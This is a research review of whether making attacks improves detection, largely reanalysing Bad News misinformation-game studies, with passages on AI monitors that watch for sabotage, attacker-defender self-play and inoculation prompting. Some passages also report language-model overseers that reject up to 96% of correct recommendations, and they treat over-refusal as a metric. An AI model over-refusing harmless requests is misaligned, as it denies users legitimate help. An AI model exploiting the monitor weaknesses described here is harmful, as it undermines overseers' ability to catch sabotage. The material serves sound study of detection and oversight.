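# Whether Generating Attacks Makes People and AI Models Better at Detecting Them

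## The claim, and how to tell better detection from more suspicion

This report examines the claim that making attacks improves the maker's ability to detect them. An attack here is any content made to deceive or manipulate a person or a model. In some games about misinformation, players publish fake headlines and try to win followers. In some security courses, students write phishing messages, which are fraudulent emails that trick recipients into revealing their passwords. The designers hope that people who have made deceptive content will recognise it more readily when it comes from someone else. Similarly, AI developers train models to write malicious prompts or plant bugs in code, then use the results to make the same model, or another one, harder to fool.

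If the claim is true, it matters for how people oversee AI systems. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, count spotting malicious manipulation among an overseer's duties. They treat monitoring as a detection task in which the overseer must have access to the right cues, notice them and interpret them correctly. They say training can help with noticing and interpreting cues, and feedback on past outcomes can help with interpreting them. Practice at attacking is an obvious candidate for that training. For example, a reviewer who checks AI-written code for sabotage could first spend a week planting bugs. AI systems now do part of the checking too, so developers must also decide whether to include practice at attacking in the training of models that monitor other models.

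### Inoculation

The psychological argument for the claim comes mostly from inoculation theory, which holds that exposure to a weakened form of manipulation prepares people to resist the real thing, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. A typical treatment shows people a mild example of a manipulative message, warns them that somebody may try to manipulate them this way, and explains why the message is wrong. The warning matters because people have to feel that their position is open to attack. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* suggests that a treatment may need a certain amount of this sense of threat to trigger resistance, but that more threat does not necessarily produce more resistance. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, distinguishes treatments that target a single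 false story from those that target a technique behind many false stories, such as emotional manipulation or conspiratorial reasoning.

Nothing so far requires the learner to make anything. That part goes back to William McGuire, the theory's founder, who predicted that people who generate their own defences would resist better than people who receive them ready-made. Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, cite the prediction in support of Bad News, a game that casts the player as a producer of misinformation. The step is bigger than it looks. In ordinary active inoculation people write counterarguments, which are defences, while the game has them produce the attacks, and a benefit from one does not guarantee a benefit from the other. (*Inoculation prompting*, the subject of *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), is a different thing with a similar name: developers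 instruct a language model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards.)

### Making attacks, seeing them, and hearing whether one was right

Suppose a student on a phishing course writes ten fraudulent emails, which is production practice. Writing them also gives her exposure to ten fraudulent emails, which she could have got from a slideshow. The instructor then has her sort a mix of real and fraudulent emails and gives her feedback on each answer. If she sorts better at the end of the week, the reason could be the production practice, the exposure or the feedback. Most studies mix these, and many also add warnings and explanations.

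The difference has practical weight, since a quiz with answers costs much less to run than a course in fraud. There is also direct evidence that feedback has an effect of its own. The experiments in *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation* added feedback exercises to two misinformation games, and players told true from false better than players of the same games without the exercises, mainly because they got better at recognising real news. A study that compared the game plus feedback with no game at all would have credited the whole gain to playing the attacker. (A game may also show the player whether a fake story won followers. That is news about whether the attack worked, and it says nothing about whether the player can judge a headline.)

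A detector is a model or person that labels items as attacks or harmless, and a monitor is a detector that watches another AI system's behaviour. In adversarial training, developers reward one model, the attacker, for attacks that succeed, and another, the defender, for withstanding them. In self-play, the attacker and defender improve against each other, and one model can take both roles. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When one model takes both roles, the roles have shared weights, so whatever the model learns while attacking changes the weights it uses when defending.

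When the attacker and defender are separate models, the defender never makes an attack. It can improve only by seeing attacks that the attacker keeps adapting to the defender's weak spots, and by getting feedback, because training rewards right responses over wrong ones. A model gets something like a person's practice at making attacks only when the attacker and defender share weights. A two-model experiment therefore cannot show that making attacks helps the maker, even if the defender improves a lot.

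### The yoked control

To isolate the effect of making attacks, an experimenter needs what psychologists call a yoked control, a learner who sees exactly the attacks another learner made but makes none. For example, one person writes twenty fake headlines, and a partner who knows they are fake reads them in the same order for the same length of time. Both then sort a new mixture of true and false headlines, and the difference between their scores estimates how much writing the headlines helped. Comparing the readers with a group that neither writes nor reads shows the effect of exposure, and giving feedback to half of the pairs shows the effect of feedback.

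In the classic yoked experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) coupled two young animals so that both received the same visual input but only one controlled the movement. Only the animal in control learned to see properly. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) describes an equivalent experiment with AI agents that play Atari video games. Two networks of identical design trained on the same data in the same order, but only the active one chose the moves that generated the data. The passive one generally failed to learn well, even though the same data was enough for the active one. In another version, the passive agent began as an exact copy of a trained agent and kept learning from games played by the original, which was no longer learning. The copy's performance still decayed rapidly in all but the easiest games.

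Their explanation is that a competent player rarely makes moves it considers bad, so the passive agent sees few examples of them, overrates some, and can't correct the mistake by trying them. When the active agent made more random moves, the passive agent did substantially better relative to it. This result about learning to act may not carry over to detectors, since developers can give a detector whatever mixture of examples they like. But it does show that two learners with identical data can end up with different levels of skill.

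Yoking can also favour the active learner, because the yoked person watches someone else's choices and may find them baffling or lose patience. Brod, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Do it yourself*, tried to remove that disadvantage in a study of 95 children aged five to seven who were learning what determines how much water an object displaces. Some of the children predicted each outcome. The others watched the predictions of a fictitious child, which the researchers had matched to each watcher's starting beliefs using a statistical model. Everyone then saw the result. The children who made predictions scored 91% on the test afterwards, compared with 81% for the watchers, and 75% compared with 67% on a test of transfer to new tasks.

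In effect sizes, those gaps are d = 0.45 and d = 0.36, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium). The evidence is fairly weak, because both results rest on one-tailed tests and the groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved from before to after, possibly because scores were already close to the maximum. Predicting how far water will rise is also very different from forging a headline. Still, as a rough estimate, "doing it yourself" might add some benefit, but less than half a standard deviation, once the information is equal.

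### Discrimination and response bias

A perfect control group does not help if the final test measures the wrong thing. Suppose people rate 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones as true before training, and 55% and 25% after it. Belief in both kinds has fallen by 15 points, so on an even mixture of the two, people are still right 65% of the time. A test that measured only belief in false headlines would make the training look successful.

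Signal detection theory separates discrimination from response bias, either of which could have changed. It assumes that every headline falls somewhere on a scale of how true it seems to the reader. True headlines fall higher on average than false ones, but the two groups overlap. The reader sets a cutoff, called the criterion, and calls everything above it true. Discrimination is how far apart the two groups are. Response bias is the general tendency to answer "true" or "false", which depends on where the criterion is.

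Two formulas turn the percentages into measures of each. Let H be the share of true headlines that people rate true (the hit rate) and F the share of false headlines that they rate true (the false-alarm rate). The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A larger d′ means better discrimination. A c of zero means no bias. In this set-up, a negative c means a tendency to call things true, and a positive c means suspicion.

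| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines rated true (H) | 70% | 55% |
| False headlines rated true (F) | 40% | 25% |
| z(H) | 0.524 | 0.126 |
| z(F) | −0.253 | −0.674 |
| d′ (discrimination) | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| c (criterion) | −0.14 | +0.27 |

The training made mildly trusting readers suspicious but hardly changed their ability to tell real headlines from false ones. Testing people only on false headlines cannot reveal this, and Basol and colleagues measured their main outcome on 18 fake posts and no real ones. Their players came to find the fakes less reliable, but better detection and blanket distrust would both produce that result.

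Many researchers test people on both true and false headlines and compare the average ratings, but the gap between those averages depends partly on how people use the rating scale. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) show this in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*. Higham had moved from Canada, where the average undergraduate essay got about 70%, to Britain, where 70% is a first-class mark, and had to re-mark a batch of essays down towards an average of 62%. The marks changed even though the same essays still looked good or poor. For headlines, the three researchers modelled readers who were equally good at telling true from false but used a seven-point scale differently. The gap between average ratings of true and false headlines was 0.997 for readers who spread their answers over the scale, and 2.180 for readers who answered mostly with 1s and 7s.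 Training that only made people more emphatic could therefore appear to double their discernment.

The better measure is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve. The analyst treats each point on the rating scale as a possible cut-off between "true" and "false", calculates H and F for each, and plots H against F. Guessing gives a straight diagonal, while real discrimination bows the curve upwards. The area under the curve runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for perfect separation, and is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen true headline gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. In the same modelled cases, the area varied by only 0.019. Using the area also doesn't require assuming, as d′ does, that true and false headlines are equally spread out along the scale. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination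 Between True and Fake News*, caution that a shift towards "false" in the bias measure may mean either that people have moved their cut-off or that every headline now seems less true to them.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. When Higham and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with about 1,200 Bad News players, the apparent gain in discernment vanished. The area under the ROC curve did not change significantly (0.82 to 0.83), while a bias index rose from 0.11 to 0.25. However, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found better discrimination with no increase in bias.

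### The same trap for monitors

A monitor's hits are the attacks it flags, so the headline example is reversed. Suppose a monitor flags 60% of attacks and 30% of harmless actions before extra training, and 75% and 45% afterwards. This is the earlier example expressed as flagging rates, and d′ again goes from 0.78 to 0.80. The catch rate alone shows a 15-point improvement. But if the monitor watches 10,000 actions, of which 100 are attacks, it catches 15 more attacks than before and raises 1,485 more false alarms. The developer could have achieved nearly the same result without training by lowering the monitor's threshold.

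*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of shift in AI overseers without any training. Five language models reviewed restaurant recommendations, some correct and some with a planted error, and the researchers varied how elaborate an account of its own checking came with each one. In one condition, the customer reviews had no labels identifying which restaurant they described. There, going from no account to the most elaborate one raised the rejection of correct recommendations from 39% to 60%, while the rejection of flawed ones stayed near its ceiling (99% and then 100%). Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, d′ changed little (2.42 and 2.68), and c went from −0.94 to −1.58. Rejection counts as the positive answer here, so a more negative c means more suspicion. The effect was concentrated in three of the five models. The worst, Qwen3-Next-80B, ended up rejecting 96%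 of correct recommendations. It was about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one, so its stated confidence didn't help identify these errors.

More suspicion is sometimes worth having. On Chen and colleagues' figures, the overseers' extra false alarms are worth accepting if a missed error is at least about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm, and an overlooked act of sabotage could easily be more harmful than that. But this only bears on where to set the threshold for raising an alarm. It gives no reason to think that practice at attacking has made the monitor better at telling attacks from harmless behavior.

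*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) states, "A test that scores only hits rewards suspicion." Its remedy is to include true but surprising statements alongside the errors and score both. For a monitor, this means including harmless actions that look odd. For a defender that answers users, it means measuring over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, as well as the attack success rate, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

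## Bad News: playing the producer of misinformation

Bad News is the best-known attempt to protect people from misinformation by letting them produce it. Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, psychologists at the University of Cambridge, developed the free browser game with DROG, a Dutch media platform. More than a million people have played it, and versions exist in over 20 languages. The game targets techniques such as impersonation rather than single false stories, in the hope that people who learn to recognise a technique will recognise it on any subject.

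### What a player does

The player begins as an anonymous internet user and works up to running a fake news empire, trying to win followers without losing credibility. The game shows posts that look like Twitter messages, and at each step the player chooses what to do next, usually from a few ready-made options. The game rewards choices that fit the current level's technique and encourages players who choose something else to try it. Each technique has its own badge, and collecting all six takes about 15 minutes.

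The developers sum up the techniques in the acronym DEPICT: discrediting opponents (for instance by deflecting blame onto them), using emotional language, polarising groups, impersonating people through fake accounts, spreading conspiracy theories, and trolling (provoking outrage on purpose).

Bad News gives players little practice at producing misinformation. A student who writes ten phishing emails has to invent a pretext, find the words and imagine the victim, whereas a Bad News player mostly chooses between posts that the designers wrote. The player also gets teaching that involves no writing, including a warning about manipulation, an explanation of each technique and many examples. So if players get better at judging headlines, the teaching could easily be the reason. If they don't, that is only weak evidence that writing attacks doesn't help, because they hardly wrote any.

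### The first two tests

Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019) reported the first evaluation of the game in *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation*. They asked players to rate the reliability of a few tweet-like headlines before and after playing, and about 14,000 players did both. Players rated the fake headlines as less reliable after the game, with an effect of d = 0.52 overall and 0.16 to 0.36 for single techniques.

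Basol and colleagues pointed out several weaknesses. The players had chosen to take part, the test had only one fake headline for each technique, and there was no control group. People who see the same headlines twice may doubt them more the second time, whatever they did in between.

Their own experiment fixed the last two problems. They recruited 198 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay study participants, and randomly assigned 96 to play Bad News and 102 to play Tetris for about 15 minutes each. Everyone rated 18 fake posts on a seven-point scale before and after playing. The researchers had made up the posts so that nobody would recognise them. Ratings fell by 0.45 points among the Bad News players and by 0.09 among the Tetris players, and the difference between the groups was d = 0.60. The effect was largest for posts that discredited opponents (0.58) and smallest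 for polarising posts (0.14).

The Bad News players also became more confident in their ratings (d = 0.52 compared with Tetris), but only if their ratings had moved in the right direction. Because the test was made up of fake posts, the right direction was down. Someone who had become suspicious of everything would therefore have counted as improving, and would also be surer of their judgement.

### Better judgement or more doubt

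Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five earlier studies of Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game about COVID-19. They used ROC curves to measure how well players could tell true items from fake ones (discrimination) separately from how inclined they were to call any item false (response bias). This method requires ratings of both kinds of item, and participants in these studies had rated at least a few true ones. Where the true and fake items were comparable, players had become more inclined to call everything false but no better at telling the two apart.

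In Basol and colleagues' data, the Bad News players' discrimination between true and false items rose by d = 0.09, which is within the range of chance, while their bias towards answering "false" rose by 0.47. The Tetris players' scores on the same measures changed by 0.05 and 0.12. Almost all of the effect in that experiment was therefore increased doubt rather than better discrimination.

The first evaluation looks somewhat better for the game, with a statistically significant gain in discrimination of 0.17 alongside a bias shift of 0.40. But *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, by Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, describes a flaw in that evaluation's test. Its two true headlines were about events that had been all over the media, and players rated them near the top of the scale before playing. People rarely start doubting something they have seen on the news for months, however suspicious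 they become. The evaluation's researchers had invented the fake headlines, so players had to guess, and a little extra suspicion can easily sway a guess. On a test like this, general suspicion lowers the ratings of the fake headlines but not the true ones, which looks like better discrimination.

Seabrooke and colleagues compare these figures with those from later work. The table below adds experiments by Maertens and colleagues (2021), Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021 and 2022), Iyengar and colleagues (2023) in India, and Axelsson and colleagues (2024) in Swedish schools, with Seabrooke and colleagues' own experiment in the last row. All the figures are effect sizes for the change from before the game to after it. Positive numbers mean better discrimination in one column and more suspicion in the other. Figures in brackets are for control groups that did not play Bad News.

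| Experiment | People | Discrimination | Bias towards "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019) | about 14,200 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Basol and colleagues (2020) | 198 | 0.09 (0.05) | 0.47 (0.12) |
| Maertens and colleagues (2021), first | 118 | 0.12 (−0.20) | 1.40 (0.55) |
| Maertens and colleagues (2021), second | 110 | 0.20 (0.08) | 0.87 (0.20) |
| Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021), headline set A | 480 in both sets | 0.16 | 0.39 |
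| Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021), headline set B | | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022), first | 1,216 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022), second, set A | 968 in both sets | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022), second, set B | | 0.05 | −0.08 |
| Iyengar and colleagues (2023) | 1,002 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Axelsson and colleagues (2024) | 516 | 0.06 | not available |
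| Seabrooke and colleagues | 150 | −0.04 | 0.10 |

Two other experiments from the same review have no effect sizes to put in the table. Graham and colleagues (2023) had four teams of psychology students repeat Basol and colleagues' experiment with 353 Canadian undergraduates and more true posts than the original. Playing the game lowered belief in true posts as much, or nearly as much, as in false ones. Bias rose, and discrimination did not change significantly (p = 0.70). Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues (2023) divided 282 Americans into several groups and tested everyone once. The group that had played Bad News first was no better at discriminating than a group that had done nothing.

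Discrimination went up in eleven of the twelve rows, so the critics go slightly too far in concluding that the game makes people more suspicious and no more discerning. The median change is about 0.1, compared with 0.37 for bias. An experiment needs nearly 800 players to have a good chance of detecting a before-and-after change as small as 0.1, and most of these had fewer. A string of non-significant results is therefore roughly what one would expect whether the game has a very small benefit or none. Scores drift when people take a test twice, and most of the experiments had no control group, so drift could explain the small gains. The three control groups changed by 0.05, −0.20 and 0.08 without any training.

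The shift in bias is larger but unstable. In the 2021 experiment by Roozenbeek and colleagues, players who rated headline set A before and after the game became more suspicious by 0.39, and those who rated set B by only 0.07. In their second 2022 experiment, the shift was 0.19 with one set and −0.08 with the other. Everyone had played the same game, so whether Bad News appears to increase distrust depends partly on which few headlines the researchers chose.

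### The Indian exception

Iyengar and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults through Indian universities and tested them on Indian headlines. Discrimination improved by 0.45, more than twice as much as in any other experiment in the table. The true headlines were not so well known that everyone already believed them.

The design had a weakness, though, because all participants rated the same set of eight headlines before the game and the same second set after it. If the second set happened to be easier, scores would have risen even without the game. The usual remedy is counterbalancing, in which half the participants get the sets in reverse order so that any difference in difficulty cancels out.

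This matters because there were so few headlines. Each set contained two true headlines and six fake ones, which makes twelve possible true-fake pairs. The area under a person's ROC curve is the share of those pairs in which they rate the true headline higher, with ties counting half. Each true headline appears in six of the twelve pairs, so one that sounds odd can lower a person's score by as much as 0.5, from a perfect 1 to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

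Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the experiment with counterbalancing and the same headlines on 150 Indian nationals recruited through Prolific. The average area under the curve was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. Their Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured "no change" over "some change" by about ten to one. Bias did not change significantly. A sample of this size has a margin of error of about 0.16 either way, so the result is hard to reconcile with an effect of 0.45 but compatible with one of 0.1. The researchers say they might have found an improvement with a larger sample, but question whether so small an effect would be worth the resources needed to find it.

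The follow-up doesn't show that the order of the headlines produced the Indian result. If the second set was easier, the 74 people who saw the sets in the original order should have improved, as Iyengar and colleagues' participants did, and the 76 who saw them reversed should have got worse. Neither happened, so something else must have differed between the two experiments. It could have been the participants, since one team recruited through colleges and the other through a website for paid volunteers. The headlines had also aged, and the game may have changed, since its developers update it from time to time. Nobody has established which of these matters, so the 0.45 remains an unexplained outlier.

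### Pooling the experiments

When single experiments are this noisy, it makes sense to combine them. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42 studies of inoculation with 42,530 people and reported better discernment. The result is widely cited, including in the American Psychological Association's consensus statement on health misinformation.

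The meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues deserves little weight here. Loughnan and colleagues (2025), in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, checked it against the original studies. By their count, the estimate for belief in misinformation included at least 11 studies that did not belong, which carried 36% of the weight. The estimate for belief in real information also included at least 11 such studies, which carried 41% of the weight. They also found badly wrong sample sizes. Lu and colleagues also compared "active" with "passive" treatments, but they sorted them by medium when they should have sorted them by whether participants helped to produce the refutation.

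Two weeks before that letter appeared, Lu, Hu and colleagues had reworded their methods in *Correction* (2025), for example to allow quasi-experimental studies where they had originally required randomised trials. According to Seabrooke and colleagues, inoculation mostly lowered people's trust in real news too in the studies that both Lu's team and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had analysed.

Simchon and colleagues made a much better case for inoculation. Van der Linden co-wrote the paper, so it is partly the developers' reply to their critics, and it uses the critics' own method, signal detection theory. In its 33 experiments, both the games and the short videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall.

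The cognitive scientist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, gives as the central result that inoculated people caught more false items than the control groups did for any given number of false alarms. Their ROC curve lies above the control groups' curve along its whole length. Stafford notes that the team preregistered the analysis and published its data and code, and says the result moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works.

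The earlier experiments partly support this reply. If the true gain is small, experiments with a hundred or two hundred people will usually miss it, but an analysis of 37,025 people should find it. On this view, the critics concluded that there was no effect because the experiments lacked the statistical power to detect it.

*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 30 experiments with 30,530 people and comes to the opposite conclusion. It also uses signal detection theory, inside a network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments at once through their shared control groups. The analysis found that inoculation made people more likely to call information false but no better at telling true from false.

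According to the supplement to Sun and colleagues' analysis, inoculation changed discrimination (d′) by 0.002 compared with control groups, with a 95% credible interval from −0.127 to 0.144. It moved the criterion towards "false" by 0.104, with an interval from 0.008 to 0.212.

These changes are small. For someone who believes 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones, a shift of 0.104 in the criterion would lower those figures to about 66% and 36%. A gain in discrimination of 0.144, the top of the range, would change them to about 72% and 37%.

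### Why the two analyses disagree

Sun and colleagues had far less evidence about inoculation than their total of 30,530 suggests, because that total covers everything from media literacy lessons to cash rewards for right answers. Their estimates for inoculation come from a main analysis of 19,260 people, only 729 of whom had received it. An extended analysis raised that number to 2,711 and added 1,466 people who had received inoculation together with feedback. Simchon and colleagues' participants all came from inoculation experiments. The range that Sun and colleagues give for discrimination includes a small benefit, so the two analyses conflict less on discrimination than their conclusions do.

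The scoring probably matters too. To make the studies comparable, Sun and colleagues converted every rating to either "true" or "false", which loses information. Suppose a player rates a fake headline and a true one both 3 out of 7 before the game, then rates the fake one 1 and the true one 3 afterwards. The player has started to tell them apart, but the converted ratings don't change because all four count as "false".

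A seven-point scale also has a midpoint, and an answer of 4 fits neither category. Sun and colleagues treated such answers as missing and dropped the people who gave them, which removed 27.68% of participants overall. These people were by definition undecided about something, and it is possible that training helps them most. The researchers also ran a check on studies whose scales have no midpoint, but it included no inoculation participants.

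The choice of statistical model seems less important, since the two teams' models differed much less than the inputs did. Both teams fitted Bayesian models, and Sun and colleagues' model lets the effect vary between experiments, as hierarchical models like the one Simchon and colleagues used normally do.

If there is a reason to doubt Simchon and colleagues' result, Stafford thinks it is that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. Combining many experiments averages out random error, but not a mistake they share. Perhaps the fake items in these studies carry unusually clear signs of manipulation. People could then learn to spot those signs and score better in every experiment, yet get little better at judging the news they actually read. Stafford stresses that he doesn't know of any such flaw, but he argues that 33 similar studies should not count as 33 times the evidence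 of one study that contradicts them.

The critics are also a small group, and Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke wrote most of the critical papers. But Graham's team and Sun's team, which share no authors with either side, both found that participants became more suspicious without getting better at telling misinformation from reliable information. According to Seabrooke and colleagues, one experiment in a 2024 paper by Maertens and colleagues, whose earlier work helped make the game popular, found the same.

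Differences in data and scoring can explain much of the disagreement about discrimination, but they explain the disagreement about bias less well. Most of the Bad News experiments in the table found a clear rise in suspicion, and in the three with a control group, the rise was much larger among players than among controls. Yet Simchon and colleagues found no rise across their whole collection. Variation between headline sets and the inclusion of other games and videos in the collection may account for part of this, but that is a guess.

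On this evidence, Bad News probably improves players' ability to tell real items from fake ones by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and it may not improve it at all. The game became famous for effects of 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations, but those came from ratings of fake items alone and mostly measured general suspicion.

### Why knowing the tricks may not help much

Seabrooke and colleagues offer three explanations for why players gain so little even if they learn the six techniques. The simplest is that the game spends nearly all its time on misinformation and hardly any on what reliable news looks like. Players need some knowledge of both to tell them apart.

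Another is that the techniques are poor clues to falsehood. Reputable newspapers also use polarising and emotional language. One of the fake posts in Basol and colleagues' experiment read, "New study shows that right-wing people lie more often than left-wing people". A player who has earned the polarisation badge will notice that this sets two groups against each other. But headlines about real studies with divisive findings look much the same, so the player can't tell from the wording whether this study took place.

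This may also explain part of the dispute. Simchon and colleagues describe their outcome as telling reliable news from unreliable news, and the wider aim as telling credible content from manipulative content. A person can get better at spotting manipulative wording without getting better at spotting falsehoods. If a test's fake items all use the six techniques and its true items are plainly worded, the two skills produce the same score. If the true items included divisive headlines, the scores would differ, and a game that teaches the techniques might even do harm.

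The last explanation is that the game teaches explicit rules, while people judge headlines largely by feel. When Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues (2024) asked people how they had judged each headline, they mostly said they had guessed or used intuition, yet they did better than chance. Training this intuition with many examples might therefore work better than teaching a list of tricks. Some support comes from another task, in which Seabrooke and colleagues (2025) found that such training markedly improved people's ability to tell real images from AI-generated ones. The evidence is weaker for news, because two groups in the 2023 experiment with 282 Americans learned from examples and did no better on the final test than the people who had played Bad News or done nothing.

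On the whole, people are not too trusting of news, which weakens the case for making them more suspicious. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, summarise 303 results from 67 papers with 194,438 participants. In 298 of the results, people rated true news as more accurate than false news, usually by a wide margin. In 203, they made more mistakes by doubting true stories than by believing false ones. Training that pushes people further towards doubt adds to this more common kind of mistake, which can also be the more harmful kind. For example, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham think that rejecting sound evidence about COVID-19 vaccines does more damage than believing that 5G masts cause the disease.

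None of these experiments can show whether playing the attacker contributes anything. Tetris players, like Bad News players, spend 15 minutes on a game, but they see no misinformation, get no warning and learn no techniques. Basol and colleagues acknowledged this difference between their control condition and the game. Seabrooke and colleagues would prefer a control group that sees the same posts in the same kind of game but gets no training in spotting fakes, which would show what the training adds to seeing the posts. To find out what the role of producer adds, researchers would also need a yoked control group, which gets the same explanations and sees the posts that other players chose.

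## Writing misinformation compared with reading about it

Bad News players write very little, so other experiments give better evidence about people who invent falsehoods themselves. Some compare a group that writes with a group that reads, and others remove the writing but keep the rest of the training. None of the misinformation experiments uses a yoked control, but they fall short of that standard in different ways, so comparing them is still useful.

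### McGuire's writers and readers

In the oldest comparison, McGuire's, people wrote defences of their own beliefs. In 1961 he and Demetrios Papageorgis tested the vaccine analogy on beliefs that people had never heard attacked. They chose health truisms, such as the advice to brush one's teeth after every meal or to have a yearly chest X-ray. According to *Resistance to Persuasion* (Vinson, 1978), more than 75% of the students they tested marked complete agreement with these truisms, 15 on a 15-point scale.

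Each student then took part in several conditions, each with a different truism. For an "active" defence, the student was given a truism and a one-sentence argument against it, and wrote a refutation of that argument. For a "passive" defence, the student read a finished refutation and underlined the crucial clauses. Other versions used arguments in favour of the truism instead of a refutation. Two days later, the students read a longer attack on each truism.

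Average agreement with a belief was 12.62 with no attack and 6.64 after an attack with no prior defence. Agreement after an attack was 10.22 when a refutation came first. It was 7.39 when supporting arguments came first, which was not reliably better than no defence.

Those figures combine writers and readers. When McGuire separated them, the readers had resisted the attacks better, contrary to his prediction about self-made defences. He thought this was because people argue badly for beliefs they have never had to defend, such as the value of brushing their teeth. In a second experiment, readers again did better when the attack repeated arguments the defence had already answered, but they lost this advantage when the attack used new ones, a result closer to his prediction.

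The comparison wasn't quite fair to the writers, who started from a single sentence while the readers got a finished message. It also measured whether students held on to a belief, not whether they could tell true from false. One of the beliefs was that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray, which doctors no longer recommend, so the students who resisted best on that topic may have been rejecting a sound argument.

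Researchers have since used the word "active" for quite different treatments. In *Inoculation Can Reduce the Perceived Reliability of Polarizing Social Media Content*, Harrop, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) define active inoculation as people generating their own counterarguments, but their example is Bad News, a game in which players produce the attacks. A World Bank team uses the word for a game in which players judge messages and produce nothing. A finding that active inoculation works better than passive could therefore be about any of these treatments, and it is evidence about writing attacks only if the participants wrote some.

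### Writing misleading headlines

*Can Creating Misinformation Enable its Discernment?* reports a preregistered experiment with 646 people in India, divided into three groups. One group wrote misleading headlines using common fake-news tactics, another only read about the tactics, and the third did neither. Before and after this, everyone rated the reliability of true and false headlines, how willing they would be to share them, and how confident they were.

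Both the writers and the readers got better at telling true headlines from false ones. This is mildly encouraging for this kind of training, but it gives little reason to prefer writing over reading about the tactics. Writing could still have a small advantage. With three equal groups of about 215 people, comparing two groups' final scores would usually detect a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations, but would often miss a much smaller one.

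Even the improvement is uncertain, because it disappeared when the researchers adjusted for political ideology and "dark" personality traits (usually narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). The experiment assigned people to groups at random, which should spread such traits evenly, so adjusting for them should make the estimated effect more precise without changing it much. The effect most likely disappeared because it was barely distinguishable from chance to begin with, or because the groups happened to differ in those traits. The researchers call the effects imprecise.

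After either treatment, people were less willing to share headlines of any kind, including true ones. This resembles the general suspicion that Bad News seems to produce.

The researchers also rated the headlines that people had written. Those who wrote more creative and misleading headlines were less willing to share news afterwards, which the researchers interpret as a sign of critical evaluation. They may be right, but they did not assign people to write well or badly, so the better writers may have been more careful people or have taken the whole task more seriously. Their caution also extended to all headlines, so it is weak evidence that skill at writing fake news helps people recognise it.

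The design also doesn't separate the effect of writing from the effect of seeing examples. The readers learned about the tactics, whereas the writers also spent time with the concrete examples they wrote. If the writers had done better, the examples could have been the reason. McGuire's explanation for his result suggests that the examples could also have made the writers do worse, since a novice's fake headlines may be poor ones to learn from. A yoked control, in which each reader sees the headlines one writer produced, would give both groups the same examples. Giving another group professionally made fakes would show how much the quality of the examples matters.

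### A game in which players write freely

*Breaking the News* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-player game in which players write their own messages instead of choosing from ready-made options. The game is set in a fictional country during an epidemic. One player, the Influencer, writes posts promoting an untested traditional remedy. The other, the Journalist, writes replies to debunk those posts and argue for a medicine that has been through clinical trials. A language model plays five citizens with different personalities, and both players try to win their trust over four rounds.

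The researchers tested 47 players on 20 headlines, half real and half fake, at least a week before the game and again right after it. Among the 44 who answered everything, the average number of correct answers rose from 11.5 to 12.5, a gain of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Because the headlines were evenly split, becoming more suspicious of all headlines would not easily produce this gain on its own.

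A separate group of 50 people spent about an hour reading 40 false social media posts on similar topics, knowing they were false. Their scores did not improve significantly (p = 0.20, compared with 0.007 for the players). Tang and colleagues conclude that exposure to labelled misinformation is not enough to make people better at identifying it.

This result is only weak evidence that writing misinformation helps more than reading about it, a comparison the other studies lack. One group's improvement can be statistically significant and another's not, even when the difference between them isn't significant. If the readers' scores also rose, as the sign of their test statistic suggests, a rough calculation from the two groups' statistics puts the gap between their improvements at about 1.1 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The researchers also recruited the readers separately,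 so the groups may have differed from the start.

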